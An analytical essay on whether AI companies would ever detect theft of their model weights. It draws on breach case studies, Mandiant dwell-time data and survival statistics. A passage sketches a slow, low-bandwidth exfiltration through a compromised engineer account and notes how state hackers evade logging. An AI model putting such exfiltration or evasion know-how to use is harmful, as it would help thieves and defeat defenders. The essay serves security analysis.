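# Undetected Theft of AI Model Weights and the Limits of Learning from Breaches

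## How organisations learn from security breaches

Organisations often fix their security only after a breach. The breach brings in investigators, frees money that managers had held back, and gives staff an argument for changes they had wanted for years. None of this starts until the organisation discovers the breach. Many victims find out at once, because the attacker locks their computers and demands payment. A thief who only copies a file leaves the original working and no obvious sign of loss.

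Undetected copying is a particular worry for companies that develop advanced AI. Their most valuable asset is a set of files, the model weights, which an intruder could copy without altering them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. There may have been no successful thefts, but the record would look the same if thefts had happened and nobody had noticed.

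### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. They are stored in large files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American policy research organisation, examined how to protect them. It focused on weights because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief pays only these running costs. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

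A company's know-how is harder to steal all at once than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and design knowledge as scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Weights are stored in one place, so a single successful copy takes everything. Their size gives some protection, because the files for a leading model run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to spot or block than an engineer passing on a design from memory.

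Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems. The owner still has the original data, so the loss is easy to miss. For many kinds of data, the owner can limit the damage afterwards, as when a company changes a stolen password or a bank cancels a stolen card number. A developer cannot cancel or change stolen model weights in this way. They run on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch the copy off or monitor its use, and retiring the original does not affect it. Even if the authorities seized the thief's computers, nobody could prove that no other copy existed. The copy loses some of its value as newer models appear, but it keeps every capability it had when it was stolen.

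By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, or two on a looser count, whose weights had leaked and could not be taken back. A language model from Meta leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders, and both leaks became known because the weights appeared online.

### Who might want one

Criminals could sell stolen weights or demand money not to publish them. Employees and contractors may already have the access that an outsider would have to break in to get. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that a former Google employee faced charges in 2024 of stealing AI trade secrets.

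In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of aggressive distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without access to its weights (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The accusation is evidence that these companies want the capabilities of American models, but not that any of them has stolen weights. It may even be evidence against theft, since a company that gets enough from distillation has less reason to risk a break-in.

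States have the strongest motive to steal weights and say nothing. The Cipher Brief argues that China would gain most from models that American companies use internally and have not released. Its military and hackers could use them, and its developers could distil them into smaller models and so get round export controls on chips. None of these uses requires publishing anything. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, points out that the developer could easily recognise a stolen model if a state released it or sold access to it, so a careful thief would do neither.

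RAND's Security Levels rank a developer's protection by the attackers it can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, and most standard operations by leading state hackers at SL4. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The levels include monitoring, but they don't separately rate whether a company would notice a thief who got through.

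### Six steps from theft to reform

An organisation that learns from a breach of its own goes through six steps:

1. The theft happens.
2. It leaves a trace, such as an entry in an access log or a jump in network traffic.
3. Someone notices the trace, or hears of the theft some other way, and recognises it for what it is.
4. Investigators establish what the thief took.
5. They find the cause: how the thief got in, and which weakness allowed it.
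6. The organisation changes its practice.

Steps four and five are the core of incident response, the investigation and clean-up after an organisation discovers an intrusion. A theft's detection probability is the chance that it reaches step three within a stated period.

The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) lets an outsider follow one ransomware attack through all six. The first evidence of an intruder on the Library's network is from 23:29 on 25 October 2023. Less than an hour later, monitoring software blocked some suspicious activity, and at 01:15 the IT security manager received an alert. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the activity log. In the morning, colleagues checked the logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the account's password and unblocked it. The Library now believes the activity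 was hostile reconnaissance, which competent staff had examined within hours and misjudged.

At 01:30 on 28 October, about 440GB of data left the British Library's network without anyone there noticing. At 07:35 a member of the technology team could not get into the network, and by 09:15 the Library had invoked its crisis plan. The attackers, a gang known as Rhysida, had encrypted or destroyed much of its server estate. Jisc, the Library's internet provider, identified the outflow only after the Library raised the alarm. Logs showed that the dwell time, the period between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion, was at least 56 hours, and the Library thought it was more likely three days or longer. The Library discovered the attack because of the encryption. If the gang had only copied the files and left, Jisc would still have had the traffic figures, but the Library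 would have had little reason to ask about them.

The gang's business model also helped with step four. When the Library refused to pay, the gang put the files up for auction and then published them on the dark web, where staff could go through them. The files came to about 600GB, or just under half a million documents. Roughly 60% were whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel teams' drives. The other 40% were files and folders with words such as "passport" or "confidential" in their names. The attackers had also copied and taken 22 databases, whose exact contents the Library could not check until it had rebuilt some of its systems. The review does not explain the difference between the 600GB total and the 440GB that Jisc saw leaving.

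Step five was never completed because the attackers had deleted logs and wrecked servers to cover their tracks, and the Library's advisers could not be certain where they had come in. The most likely route was a stolen privileged login, used on a remote-access server that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). The *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, attributes the attack's escalation to the lack of multi-factor authentication on an administrator account.

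The Library changed its practice anyway. Its board approved a rebuilding programme that December, and the Library planned to bring forward much of the money already set aside for more secure infrastructure. The new design divides the network into segments and extends multi-factor authentication. One of the review's 16 lessons is to carry out an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of intrusion, such as the alert of 26 October. The case suggests that some of the six steps are more necessary than others. An organisation has to notice a breach before it can respond, but it can then tighten security wherever it suspects a weakness, even if it knows only part of what it lost and is not certain how.

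### A theft that stops at step two

An intruder could take over the account of an AI company engineer who works with the weights every day. Sending out a one-terabyte weights file over 30 days would take a steady rate of about 3 megabits per second, roughly what one person uses to stream video.

The theft leaves traces. The access log records that the engineer's account opened the file, and network equipment counts the outgoing data. But the account was authorised to open the file, and the transfer adds little traffic to a busy network. The original file is unchanged, the model goes on serving customers, no computer stops working, and no ransom note arrives. After some months the log retention period ends and the company deletes the logs, including the evidence of the theft. Nobody opens an investigation, so steps four to six never begin. If asked, the company would say in good faith that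 it knew of no theft of its weights.

RAND's benchmarks for its five security levels include an access log at SL1 and logging of all sensitive interactions at SL2. Ongoing automated detection of unusual activity first appears at SL3. A company below SL3 may therefore have a complete but unexamined record of a theft.

The example is designed to fail at step two, but a real theft might not. Intruders make mistakes, and some move data much faster than the one in the example. An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave a protected system, could also make the copying impractically slow. Thiergart and colleagues specify a physical egress limit around the computers that hold the weights, meant to prevent exfiltration even if other security measures fail. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little hindrance to work, while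 others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use. A cap can help prevent a theft, but it doesn't help a company discover one that has already happened.

### Late, never, and what a company can plan on

Examples like this one prompt three claims about AI companies, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a company may learn of a theft late. Investigated breaches in other industries provide a direct test, because the records show when the intruder got in and when the victim found out. RAND said that most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

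A bolder claim is that a company may never learn of a theft at all. No list of known cases can show how often this happens, because it leaves out undetected thefts. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. This is weak evidence that victims miss attacks, because a victim can know about an attack and keep quiet. Support for the claim has to be indirect, such as thefts discovered only by accident or tests in which companies miss attacks staged by people they have hired.

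The last claim is that learning from thefts of its own weights is not a workable plan for an AI company. This can be true even if every theft is eventually discovered. Discovering a theft after three years may lead to an excellent reform, but the thief has had the model for three years and will keep it. Showing that some thefts are never discovered would not prove the claim. A company that suffered many small thefts, caught a fair share of them quickly and could bear the losses might still learn enough from the ones it caught. Retailers tolerate shoplifting in roughly this way. For weights, much depends on how many thefts a company could withstand, which may be none for the most dangerous models. The claim also does not rule out learning from other sources, such as break-ins at other organisations, failed attempts and staged attacks.

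### Knowing about a breach and not acting

The company in the silent-copy example would change if it knew about the theft, so its failure is one of information. An organisation that knows about a breach and still does not reform shows a failure of will. *Security Incident Response Criteria* (2015) cites earlier researchers who argued that organisations pay too little attention to learning from incidents. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a software team that had formally analysed a failure and written up its lessons, yet changes to system settings kept causing incidents. The team had fixed the specific faults, but it was unclear whether the organisation was learning the lesson.

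When the British Library introduced multi-factor authentication in 2020, it left out access to its own servers, citing practicality, cost and the effect on other work. Staff recorded the omission as a risk, and the Library later conceded that it had perhaps underestimated the consequences. It knew of the weakness for three years but fixed it comprehensively only after the attack. Other organisations also often spend more on security after a breach they know about. Managers seem to respond less to a known weakness than to a known breach, and they cannot respond to a theft they have not detected.

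The two failures call for different remedies. Deadlines, audits and a director who asks awkward questions can help an organisation reform after a breach, but only if someone has found it. The failures can also reinforce each other. A company that declines to pay for monitoring will discover fewer of its breaches, and its clean record will then make monitoring look like a poor use of money.

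## How long intruders go unnoticed in investigated cases

Incident-response companies, which clean up after break-ins, record when the intruder got in and when the victim found out. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google-owned Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median time between intrusion and discovery, called dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. High-tech companies were the largest group of victims, at 17%.

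With a median of two weeks, an AI company might hope to catch a thief who copies its model weights slowly before the copying is finished. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which intrusions the median covers and how the victims discovered them.

### Dating an intrusion

Investigators date the start of an intrusion by working backwards to the earliest activity they can attribute to an attacker. In one ransomware case from 2025, Mandiant traced the start to a browser session in which someone visited a compromised website and the FAKEUPDATES malware was placed on the computer. The investigators dated the intrusion from the file's creation time. About 70 minutes later a second gang received access, and about 45 minutes after that it began exploring the network by hand. An investigator who found only this manual exploration would have dated the break-in almost two hours too late. In a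 longer intrusion, the same mistake could make the date wrong by months.

Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, even if the victim takes another month to discover that a file was stolen, or never discovers it.

Errors in the start date mostly make the dwell time look too short, because investigators can date an intrusion only from surviving evidence and the real entry may have come earlier. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that deleted records of its logins on Linux systems, edited audit logs and changed the timestamps on files it had touched. The group also deleted its malware after starting it, so it ran only in memory on machines that rarely rebooted. An intruder who uses a stolen password may leave even less evidence of when the intrusion began, because the first sign is a valid login.

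Dwell time also starts when the intruder gets in, but an AI company worried about theft needs to know the time between the copying of the weights and the discovery of the intrusion. An intruder may copy the weights in the first week or take half a year to find them, so dwell time is only an upper limit on that delay.

### What a 14-day median leaves out

The median is the middle value when cases are sorted by length, so it doesn't depend on how long the longest ones last. Suppose seven intrusions last 2, 3, 5, 14, 40, 400 and 900 days. The median is 14 days, although the mean is 195. If the longest had lasted 2,000 days, the median would still be 14. Now add four ransomware attacks that each end on day five with a ransom note. The median drops to five days, even though no victim has become better at finding intruders and two of the intrusions still lasted more than a year.

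Mandiant publishes the spread of dwell times as well as the median:

| Time before discovery | All cases, 2018 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 | Other cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week or less | 15.0% | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13.0% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
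| 1 to 5 years | 18.0% | 5.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

About 38% of the intrusions investigated in 2025 lasted longer than 30 days, which is enough time to finish the one-terabyte transfer in the earlier example if the thief found the weights immediately. Nearly 12% lasted more than six months. The rounded shares are consistent with about 400 dated cases, so the 0.2% in the bottom row may be a single intrusion.

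For espionage the median was 122 days, or about four months. An AI company that expects state hackers to try to steal its weights should start from this figure. Over 122 days, a thief could copy out a terabyte at about 0.8 megabits per second, roughly a quarter of the rate in the earlier example. Mandiant attributes the long stays to deliberate care by these groups, which use administrative tools already on the victim's network, keep custom malware to a minimum and remove traces of their work. An Iranian group that Mandiant calls UNC1549 kept its access to some organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for up to two years or slightly more.

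The median was also 122 days in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Several went unnoticed for more than a year. Their dwell time means something different from a hacker's, because their employer gave them an account and they spend most of each day doing the job. They want to keep the salary for as long as possible, so a long stay is not evidence that they were stealing throughout. It does show how long a person with a false identity can hold legitimate access, the kind a thief of model weights would want.

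Other security companies and survey firms also publish dwell times, and their numbers can differ widely even when they agree about each breach. A company whose customers mostly call about ransomware would report a figure near Mandiant's ransomware median of nine days, while one that specialised in espionage would report something closer to 122 days. The method of calculation matters too, because a few cases that last for years can raise the mean above the median, and counting the days spent removing the intruder raises the figure further.

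Even within one company's data, a region's median can change considerably from year to year because the mix of cases changes. Mandiant's median for Asia-Pacific and Japan rose from 6 days in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Over the same period, the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 27 days to 20, and the median for the Americas rose from 10 to 12. Mandiant attributes the Asia-Pacific rise to several stealthy intrusions, some by spies and some by criminals who watched a company for months before diverting its payments.

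### Who noticed first

In 52% of the 2025 cases, the victim's own staff or systems found the first evidence. In 34%, an outsider such as the police, a national response team or a security company told the victim. In the remaining 14%, the attacker told them, typically in a ransom note.

The median dwell time was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 7 when the attacker told them, and 25 when another outside party did (one of Mandiant's charts gives 26). The last figure may be higher because outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim has already missed, which probably include the better-hidden ones, and not necessarily because outsiders are slow.

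The share of victims who found their own intruder rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the report, Kutscher (2026) interprets the rise as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their networks. But the share has also varied widely in the past, from 62% in 2017 and 59% in 2020 to 37% in 2022. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it went from 41% to 60% within a year. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in which victims called Mandiant, so a nine-point rise in one year is weak evidence that victims in general are getting better at finding intruders.

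Attackers sometimes reveal the theft themselves, even when they have only copied data. In 2025 a criminal group broke into companies through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software. Mandiant found break-ins dating from August. In September the group sent emails saying that it had stolen documents and wanted payment, so a company that had missed the break-in would have learned of it from the email.

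Many thieves never send such an email. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. In 10% of all investigations, the attacker stole data and demanded money without encrypting anything, and in another 6% the attacker also encrypted data. In the remaining 24% or so, the attacker stole data but did not demand money. Theft of model weights by a state would belong in this last group, where the victim has to rely on its own monitoring or a well-informed outsider to discover the theft.

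### Why the median fell from 416 days

Mandiant's figures go back to 2011, when the median time an intruder went unnoticed was more than a year. The table lists the medians for selected years, with separate columns for intrusions that victims found themselves and those they heard about from someone else.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Found by the victim (days) | Heard from someone else (days) | Share found by the victim |
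|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The obvious explanation for the decline is that detection improved. Reed (2023), writing for IBM when the median had just reached a record low of 16 days, cited the report as saying that partnerships and information sharing had played an essential role. If that is right, an AI company can expect to benefit from the same progress.

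A less encouraging possibility is that more attackers now announce themselves. The attacker was the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025, compared with 10% of other cases. When ransomware victims learned of the attack from the attacker, the median dwell time was five days. That figure measures how long the gang needed to prepare, and it would be the same if the victim had no monitoring. As in the seven-intrusion example, a growing share of such attacks lowers the overall median even if detection does not improve. Mandiant accepts that the mix of cases matters, and attributes the latest rise, from 11 days to 14, largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

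The 2025 figures allow a rough test of how much ransomware can explain. Ransomware made up only 13% of the investigations. In 59% of the other cases, victims learned of the intrusion within 30 days, so the median without ransomware is still between 8 and 30 days.

Thieves who demand money without encrypting anything also announce themselves, so the test should exclude their cases too. Among the remaining 2025 cases, the median time to discovery was 9 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and at most 26 days for those that outsiders reported. The median for the two groups together was therefore at most 26 days, far below the 101 days of 2017 and the 416 days of 2011. Attackers' announcements can explain only a small part of the fall.

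Among intrusions that victims discovered themselves, the median duration also fell, from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. This measure excludes cases where the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Intrusions lasting more than six months have become rarer too, falling from 32% of all cases in 2018 to about 13% in 2025 even among cases that did not involve ransomware.

The column for victims who were told by someone else is harder to interpret. Mandiant's long-run chart of who noticed first appears to count attackers as outsiders, since its external share for 2025 is 48%, the sum of the 34% and the 14%. If the older medians also include notice from attackers, ransom notes helped bring them down from 320 days. The rise from 11 days to 25 in the last row may also be partly due to a change of definition, because the 25-day median excludes notice from attackers. In the Americas,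 where Mandiant still combines the two kinds of notice, the median rose less steeply, from 10 days to 17.

Detection therefore does seem to have improved, but the figures don't show which intruders victims got better at detecting. Criminals may act faster than they used to, whether or not they demand a ransom. In cases where one gang broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the second gang got in fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Intruders who act quickly tend to set off alerts quickly, which makes the victim's monitoring look better than it would against a patient intruder.

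The long series groups cases by who noticed the intrusion, not by the attacker's motive, so it cannot show how much sooner victims now find spies. The median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, longer than the median for all cases in 2016 or 2017. An AI company that judged its own prospects by the fall from 416 days to 14 would be assuming that state hackers had become easier to find at the same rate as other intruders.

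### A 393-day stay and a 90-day log

The longest average dwell time in the report, 393 days, was for intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets an attacker send commands to a compromised machine. Mandiant links BRICKSTORM to a suspected Chinese espionage group. Because the 393-day figure is an average, which a few very long intrusions may have raised, it is not directly comparable with the medians of 14 and 122 days.

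The group put BRICKSTORM on network appliances that cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. From there it used valid login details, probably captured on the appliance, to reach the systems that run an organisation's virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The intruders copied sensitive virtual machines, including some that stored passwords and other secrets. They read the data from the copies without switching them on, so the security software on the originals raised no alarm. Mandiant also found that the group searched the mailboxes of developers and system administrators.

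Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If one of them finds an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it has lost the records of about the first 303 days, which cover the break-in and more than three-quarters of the intruder's activity. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, but they would still lose roughly the first month, including the break-in. Even in an espionage case of median length, 122 days, 90-day logs would miss the first 32 days.

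Mandiant reports that companies often keep alerts from monitoring software for 180 days or more, but usually keep detailed records of what each computer was doing for only 7 to 30 days. Investigators may therefore still have an alert that someone dismissed months earlier, but no longer have the data needed to reassess it.

Investigators can still date some long intrusions from other evidence. Mandiant presumably did this to arrive at 393 days, since many victims had only 90 days of logs. Kutscher points out that the appliances themselves have little storage and cannot run the usual security tools, so an investigator may find few traces of the intruder on them.

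The missing logs make steps four and five of the path from theft to reform harder. Mandiant warns that after such a long stay, evidence of how the intruder got in will probably not exist, and that the organisation then has much less reason to trust its clean-up. It may remove the backdoor and reset every password but leave open the route the intruder first used.

Investigators may find it just as hard to establish what the intruder took. Suppose an intruder copied model weights in the third month and the AI company discovered the backdoor in the thirteenth. The network records for the third month would be long gone, so the company would know about the breach but not whether another copy of its model existed. Mandiant says organisations in this position may have to assume the worst.

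Keeping logs for long enough does not guarantee that investigators can use them to work out what an intruder did. One of Mandiant's clients had set up its network so that all traffic from a compromised segment to the cloud appeared to come from a single address, and investigators could not separate the traffic of machines they knew to be compromised from the rest. In an Akira ransomware attack, the attackers encrypted the network logs along with the servers, which made it much harder to tell whether they had stolen data.

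Some intruders go unnoticed for far longer than 393 days. *Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* (Tomlinson and Valerio, 2026) describes state-sponsored spies who remained undetected for over five years. Logs kept for 90 days would cover less than 5% of that time.

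## Why undiscovered intrusions are missing from the figures

Mandiant's dwell-time tables include only discovered intrusions, because victims hire investigators only for break-ins they know about. The 12% of intrusions that lasted more than six months are therefore 12% of the discovered ones. The tables leave out intrusions that victims will discover later and those that nobody will ever discover. Statisticians can partly correct for late discoveries. Intrusions that are never discovered are harder to correct for, because the recorded dwell times would look the same however many there were.

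### How slow discoveries drop out of the data

Investigators date a break-in only after someone has discovered it, so the delays they record leave out undiscovered cases and under-represent slow discoveries. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) explains this effect, called right truncation.

Suppose that 1,000 intrusions begin on the same day and that each has the same chance of being discovered every month, just under 3%, however long it has already lasted. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution with a median of 24 months, and the share discovered by month t is 1 − 2^(−t/24). A researcher who stops watching after 12 months will have seen 293 of the intrusions discovered. Half of those were found within about 5.5 months, so the researcher would report a median of 5.5 months instead of the true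 24.

Watching for longer reduces the bias, but slowly:

| Months of watching | Share found | Median among those found (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29% | 5.5 |
| 24 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 48 | 75% | 16.3 |
| 120 | 97% | 22.9 |

The 12-month result would hardly change if the intruders were much harder to find. With a true median of five years, the median among intrusions found in the first year would be 5.8 months, and with a true median of ten years it would be 5.9. It cannot exceed six months in this example, because when discovery is very slow, the intrusions found in the first year are spread almost evenly across it. The number found would fall to 129 in the first case and 67 in the second, but the researcher could not learn anything from that without knowing that there were 1,000 intrusions.

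The same bias affected early estimates of COVID-19's incubation period. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an analysis of data from early 2020, when people with long incubation periods had often not fallen ill yet. Correcting for the bias raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days, and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days.

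Mandiant's data differ from the example because the company groups cases by the year of the investigation, so an intrusion that began in 2019 can appear in the figures for 2025. If new intrusions had begun at a constant rate for decades, the delays among one year's discoveries would match the true delays for all intrusions that are eventually found. If intrusions are becoming more common, delays look too short, because recent intrusions outnumber old ones and can be in the data only if someone found them quickly. For example, if the true median delay were 24 months and the number of new intrusions doubled every 24 months, the median among one year's discoveries would be 12 months. Charniga and colleagues call this effect dynamical bias, and it makes delays look too long when intrusions are becoming rarer.

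Insurers have reason to correct for late discoveries because they may have to pay for breaches that have happened but not yet been reported. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, divide the number of incidents reported for a given month by the share that should have been reported by now. In the worked example, dividing 293 by 0.293 gives back the original 1,000. The correction turned an apparent recent decline in their own database into a rise.

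The correction depends on the share of incidents that should already have surfaced, and estimating that share requires a model of delays longer than any in the data. Sangari and Dallal found that many settings of their model fitted the observed delays about equally well but implied very different numbers of incidents yet to be reported. They added a penalty for delays beyond ten years to get a stable answer. The penalty may be sensible for an insurer, but it is an assumption about the slowest cases, not evidence that they are rare. When they checked their forecasts against the following year's reports, those made from the 2017 data were too low for recent months, and those made from the 2018 data were mostly too high.

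Other studies exclude incidents with long delays. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) leaves out any incident with a delay of more than one year. That rule would remove 71% of the intrusions in the worked example.

### The share that nobody ever finds

All these corrections assume that every intrusion is eventually discovered. Suppose instead that a share π of intrusions is never discovered, and let F(t) be the proportion of the rest discovered by month t. The detection probability d for a period of t months is then (1 − π)F(t). If half of all intrusions are never discovered, the chance of discovery within 12 months in the worked example falls from 29% to about 15%.

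Now take only the intrusions discovered within 12 months, as a researcher must. The proportion of them discovered by month t is

(1 − π)F(t) ÷ (1 − π)F(12) = F(t) ÷ F(12)

The factor (1 − π) cancels, so the distribution of observed dwell times doesn't depend on π. If a researcher has found 293 intrusions with a median dwell time of 5.5 months, the total could be 1,000 intrusions that will all be discovered eventually, 2,000 of which half never will be, or 10,000 of which 90% never will be. The cancellation doesn't depend on the exponential curve or the 12-month limit, so a larger sample of discovered intrusions or a better correction for late discoveries would still provide no information about π.

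Breach-notification laws do not add undiscovered intrusions to the figures, because a company has no duty to report a breach it has not found. In Maine, for example, the 30-day deadline starts on discovery. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) studied breaches that companies had reported to the authorities in eight US states. After correcting for late reports, it found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. It argues that the reporting propensity, which is the number of breaches reported in a period divided by the number that occurred, was probably constant in its data. If so, the trend is reliable, but it would look the same whether companies consistently reported 50% of breaches or 5%.

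Medical researchers deal with a similar unknown when some patients in a trial will never relapse. They use cure models, which date from the 1940s and treat the patients as a mixture of people who are cured and people who will eventually relapse. In the notation used here, the formula that Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give is

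S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

For patients, S(t) is the share who have not relapsed by time t, S₀(t) is that share among uncured patients, and π is the cured share. For intrusions, S(t) would be the share still undiscovered. Over time, S₀(t) falls towards zero, so S(t) flattens at π.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with one group of patients from a leukaemia trial. With more than seven years of data, the curve was flat for over a year at the end. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. A patient who is well at one year may be cured or may relapse later, and the data cannot show which. Stopping too early can make the cured share look too large, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). Similarly, assuming that every intrusion still hidden after a year will stay hidden would lead to an overestimate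 of π.

The necessary wait could be very long for intrusions. One test that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe divides S₀(t) by S(t) at the end of the study and requires a result below 0.05. If half of all intrusions were never found and the others took a median of 24 months to find, the result would be 0.83 after one year and would not fall below 0.05 for more than ten years.

A long wait would still not be enough, because fitting a cure model also requires the number of cases at the start. A clinical trial has a list of everyone who enrolled, including the people who never relapse, but nobody has such a list for intrusions.

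### The same problem in early AIDS research

AIDS researchers in the 1980s also lacked a list of everyone infected. To learn how long the disease took to develop, they studied people infected through blood transfusions, because the date of the transfusion was often known. But Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) point out in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, and that the data covered only those who had already developed AIDS.

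Estimates of the mean incubation period of AIDS varied widely. One early statistical analysis gave 4.5 years, and a rougher method gave 15. Later, *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) gave 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59.

Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, fitted four possible delay distributions to 2,093 American transfusion cases. From each fit they also estimated the share of infected people who would ever develop AIDS, which corresponds to 1 − π for intrusions. The last column is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and reported cases, so a lower number means a better fit.

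| Assumed distribution | Mean delay (years) | Share who ever develop AIDS | Infected transfusions to March 1985 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 | 72% | 2,016 | 3,315 |
| Erlang type 2 | 19.8 | 99% | 3,506 | 3,334 |
| Erlang type 3 | 10.9 | 96% | 1,890 | 3,436 |
| Normal | 14.3 | 100% | 8,715 | 4,250 |

The first two rows fit almost equally well, but one has a mean delay more than twice as long as the other and implies about 1,500 more infections. In one, more than a quarter of infected people never develop AIDS, while in the other almost everybody does. Roberts and Dangerfield conclude that the data could not distinguish many infections with long delays from fewer infections with short ones. Outside information helped a little by showing that the third row's 1,890 was too low, since the dataset already contained 1,986 infected transfusions from before April 1985.

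Roberts and Dangerfield leaned towards the longer delays. Researchers later followed people whose date of infection they could estimate reliably, including those who were still well, and found a median delay of roughly 8 to 11 years, depending on age. They could do this because a blood test identifies infected people before they have symptoms. Security teams have no comparable test for a network, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the intruder.

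### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population without finding every animal. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for intrusions in principle.

Suppose companies' own staff find 40 intrusions in a year, outsiders such as the police find 30, and 12 intrusions are found by both. The staff found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all intrusions, there were 100 in total. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Staff and outsiders together found 58 different intrusions, so the other 42 would have gone undetected.

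The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, an assumption that *drpop* (2021) traces to work by Petersen in 1896. Lists of intrusions are unlikely to be independent. If the police tip off a company and its staff then confirm the intrusion, it may end up on both lists. Such cases increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. With an overlap of 20, for example, the estimate would fall from 100 to 60. If the staff remove an intruder before any outsider can notice, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Mandiant's figures on who noticed first cannot be used for this calculation because they assign each case to only one group, which leaves no overlap.

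More seriously, both lists may miss the same skilled intruders. If a group so careful that neither staff nor outsiders ever caught it carried out 100 more intrusions, the lists would still contain 40 and 30 intrusions with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 200, with 142 unseen. The estimate would also be too low if the group were occasionally caught. If there were instead 400 extra intrusions and each list independently included one in 40 of them, both lists would grow by about 10 and the overlap would hardly change. The estimate would be about 163, against a true total of 500.

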